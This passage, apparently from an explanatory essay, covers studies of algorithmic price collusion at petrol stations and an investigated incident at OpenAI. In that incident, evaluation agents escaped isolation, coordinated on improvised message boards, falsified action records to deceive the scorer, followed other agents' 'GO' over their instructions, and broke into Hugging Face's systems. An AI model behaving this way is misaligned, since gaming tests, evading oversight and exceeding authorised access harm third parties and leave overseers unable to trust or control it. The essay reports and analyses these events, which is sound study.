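No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. They measured how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Because a shift in one measure could have many causes, they counted a station as an adopter only if its sharpest shifts in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when the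 software became widely available. In the final version of the study, the researchers replaced the size of price changes with reactions to oil prices and local weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

Stations that adopt new software may also have better managers or busier locations, which could raise their profits anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would adopt it. A brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one of them. With this method, the 2021 version estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%. The final version put the increase at about 15%.

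These averages hide a large difference between local markets. The 2021 results were:

| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No statistically significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | 3.2 cents per litre higher, or about 38% |

Prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 per 50-litre tank, where both rivals adopted algorithmic pricing. The published version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted it.

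Stations without local rivals did not benefit from the software, and their highest prices fell slightly. They should have benefited too if the software had raised margins just by predicting demand or tracking wholesale prices. This suggests that the higher margins came from how competing stations' pricing interacted. The comparison resembles training an agent alone to see whether a behaviour depends on other learners.

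Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a pair had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues interpret this delay as the time the algorithms needed to learn not to compete. Around the same time, stations in these pairs became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

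### Other explanations for the higher margins

The adopters' faster response to price cuts is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers identified adopters partly by their response speed, so adopters were bound to look faster on average. This selection method does not explain why they responded faster only to cuts. But even an immediate cut need not be a punishment. Tran and Yu calculated that a seller concerned only with current profit would also match part of a rival's cut.

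The one-year delay is consistent with the algorithms learning, but managers may also have needed time to trust the software or adjust its settings. The records cover only a short period after the delay. A pair that adopted in mid-2017 would have had higher margins for only about six months before the data ended.

The comparison between brands has a weakness too. If a head office introduced the software as part of a wider change in its pricing, the method could attribute the effects of the whole change to the software.

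Rival stations may also have bought the same product. A supplier that receives data from two rivals could coordinate their prices, even if neither station's algorithm learned to cooperate. Clark and Ershov could not observe which product each station used, and they recommend that competition authorities carry out a census. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the petrol brands or software companies they discuss.

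Sellers can coordinate without learning algorithms if they have good information about one another. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes Melbourne retailers that coordinated through a shared price-data platform, without speaking to each other. Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s had needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate. But information alone explains the German results poorly, because Germany had published petrol prices for years before margins rose.

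### Newer evidence from Sweden and online shops

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) is based on data showing which software each Swedish petrol station used between 2021 and 2023, so Friberg did not have to infer it. Only a handful of stations used AI. These stations changed their prices much more often after adopting it, and their average margins were somewhat lower, although they charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak in demand.

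This result is compatible with the German one. In Germany, a station gained nothing from adopting the software unless its local rivals adopted it too. Sweden had so few AI stations that most of them probably competed with stations that did not use AI.

Three of Sweden's four major petrol chains used programs that follow fixed rules. In markets with two stations, algorithms appeared to respond to price cuts faster than people did. A programmer can write a rule that produces a quick response, so a quick response does not show that software has learned to collude.

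Algorithms may sometimes help buyers in online shops. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that algorithm use had a less harmful effect on prices where shoppers found it harder to keep searching. In the researchers' model, this happens when sellers collude on advertising as well as prices, because sellers that stop outbidding each other for adverts have lower costs, which can lead to lower prices. But the researchers inferred algorithm use from how closely sellers' prices moved together, which shared costs could also cause.

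Together, the field studies give good evidence that competition in the German petrol market weakened when local rivals all changed how they set prices, but weaker evidence that learning algorithms caused this by discovering how to collude.

### Agents that OpenAI intended to work alone

Language-model agents leave much richer records than petrol stations do, including their written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes unplanned cooperation in two phases. The first was reinforcement learning, which began in May and June and used rewards to change the models' weights. The second was a July evaluation of what trained models could do. Agents in an evaluation can influence one another through what they read and do, but their scores do not change their weights.

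OpenAI let agents work together on some training tasks through an official tool for delegating work and exchanging messages. But it intended them to work alone on most tasks. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in a shared system asking other agents for it. Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own.

After the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the records of one training run that had contributed to the main model involved. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the overall rate of unapproved communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but that more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. It still describes improvised channels in training as rare. OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The improvements probably helped the monitors find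 more cases, but they don't obviously explain why serious cases became more common later in the same run.

The July evaluation used ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them apart. Some got past their isolation, cooperated, and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

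### What METR could examine

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July events and counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 95% of the agents involved in the intrusion were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

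The three investigators, one of them from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they studied, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and their remit did not cover the causes of its behaviour in training.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The message count is therefore more reliable than findings that relied on the assistants' interpretation of the agents' behavior.

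METR estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions, produced by agents testing ways to deceive the scorer. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

The first message on the main board was a request for ideas from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

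Most of the discussion concerned tasks of this kind. No OpenAI model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

Unlike agents with solvable tasks, agents with impossible ones could not earn a good score by doing the work. They could only fail or cheat, like Vaid's agents when they faced a faulty test. A larger share of agents also joined the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, which gave them more time to look for alternatives.

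ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved using the specified weakness, but only 22% had not been solved by any model. Both figures could be correct because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right, so models may have solved some of these tasks in other ways.

### Division of labour and risks for the group

Agents soon specialised. Some looked for useful information, some built tools, and others coordinated the work or recruited helpers. METR estimated that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents also developed rules for shared resources, such as posting "HOLD" to make others wait or "VETO" to block a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

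The agents often failed to coordinate. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when nobody replied. Other agents ignored requests to pause or overwrote shared work.

To help the others, some agents volunteered for experiments that might show how the scorer worked but could break their own runs and make them fail their tasks. Only other agents could benefit from the results, because an agent could not use them once its own run had finished or broken.

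The agents often had little to lose by doing this, even though it looks like the opposite of free-riding. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One recruiter told an agent that it faced "NO scoring value loss". Another agent, which still expected to pass, estimated that an experiment had more than a 10% chance of ruining its result and decided against running it. The agents were also looking for a way to cheat that would work on every task, so helping the group could eventually benefit an agent that was still running.

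Other agents refused to take part. Some described the activity as unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents established on the board when the intrusion began soon joined in. One agent paused because its next step seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

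### A mistaken belief about the scorer

Within hours of starting the board, the agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Submitting that flag would have earned them a passing score. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on how an agent obtained its flag, and they warned the others that a correct flag would not be enough.

OpenAI had not included the second check. The agents spent days trying to fool it anyway, and they intruded on Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, this effort did not improve their scores.

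The mistake is evidence about the agents' motives. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, these agents were pursuing a score under rules that existed only in the published version of the test, and they explained this in their reasoning. They were therefore acting strategically in the stronger sense, which requires beliefs about the scorer. They could not discover their mistake through trial and error, because each agent was scored only after it had finished.

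The agents also knew they were breaking the rules. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR reports that the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness and that the agents discussed this restriction at length.

### Why the agents cooperated

The logs record what agents wrote, when they wrote it and which tasks they had, but not why the model tended to cooperate in the first place. OpenAI believes the tendency came from training with the official collaboration tool. Cooperation helped agents earn rewards on tasks with that tool, so the model may have learned to seek cooperation on other tasks. OpenAI says training then reinforced the use of improvised channels.

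The rise in serious unapproved messages during training fits this explanation but does not rule out others. A language model could have learned from human writing that asking for help is useful, and an agent with an impossible task has little else to try. OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the collaboration tool, which would test the explanation directly.

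OpenAI replaced the shared system on 6 July, which removed the old messages. Some of the agents METR studied were exchanging messages again about 20 hours after the first of them started running. A few hours later, an agent that did not know about this new channel founded the main board. The agents therefore did not need to read the old messages to start exchanging messages again. However, the research model had trained while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned to do this then.

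After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. These experiments changed several things at once, so they did not isolate the effect of communication.

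It is also unclear how much the agents' interaction added. Many were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so other agents did not give them the idea. METR judged that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones, but it did not run isolated agents for comparison.

The incident came to light because the agents caused serious trouble, so it cannot show how often agents cooperate without permission. Improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, but METR's investigation did not cover how common they are.
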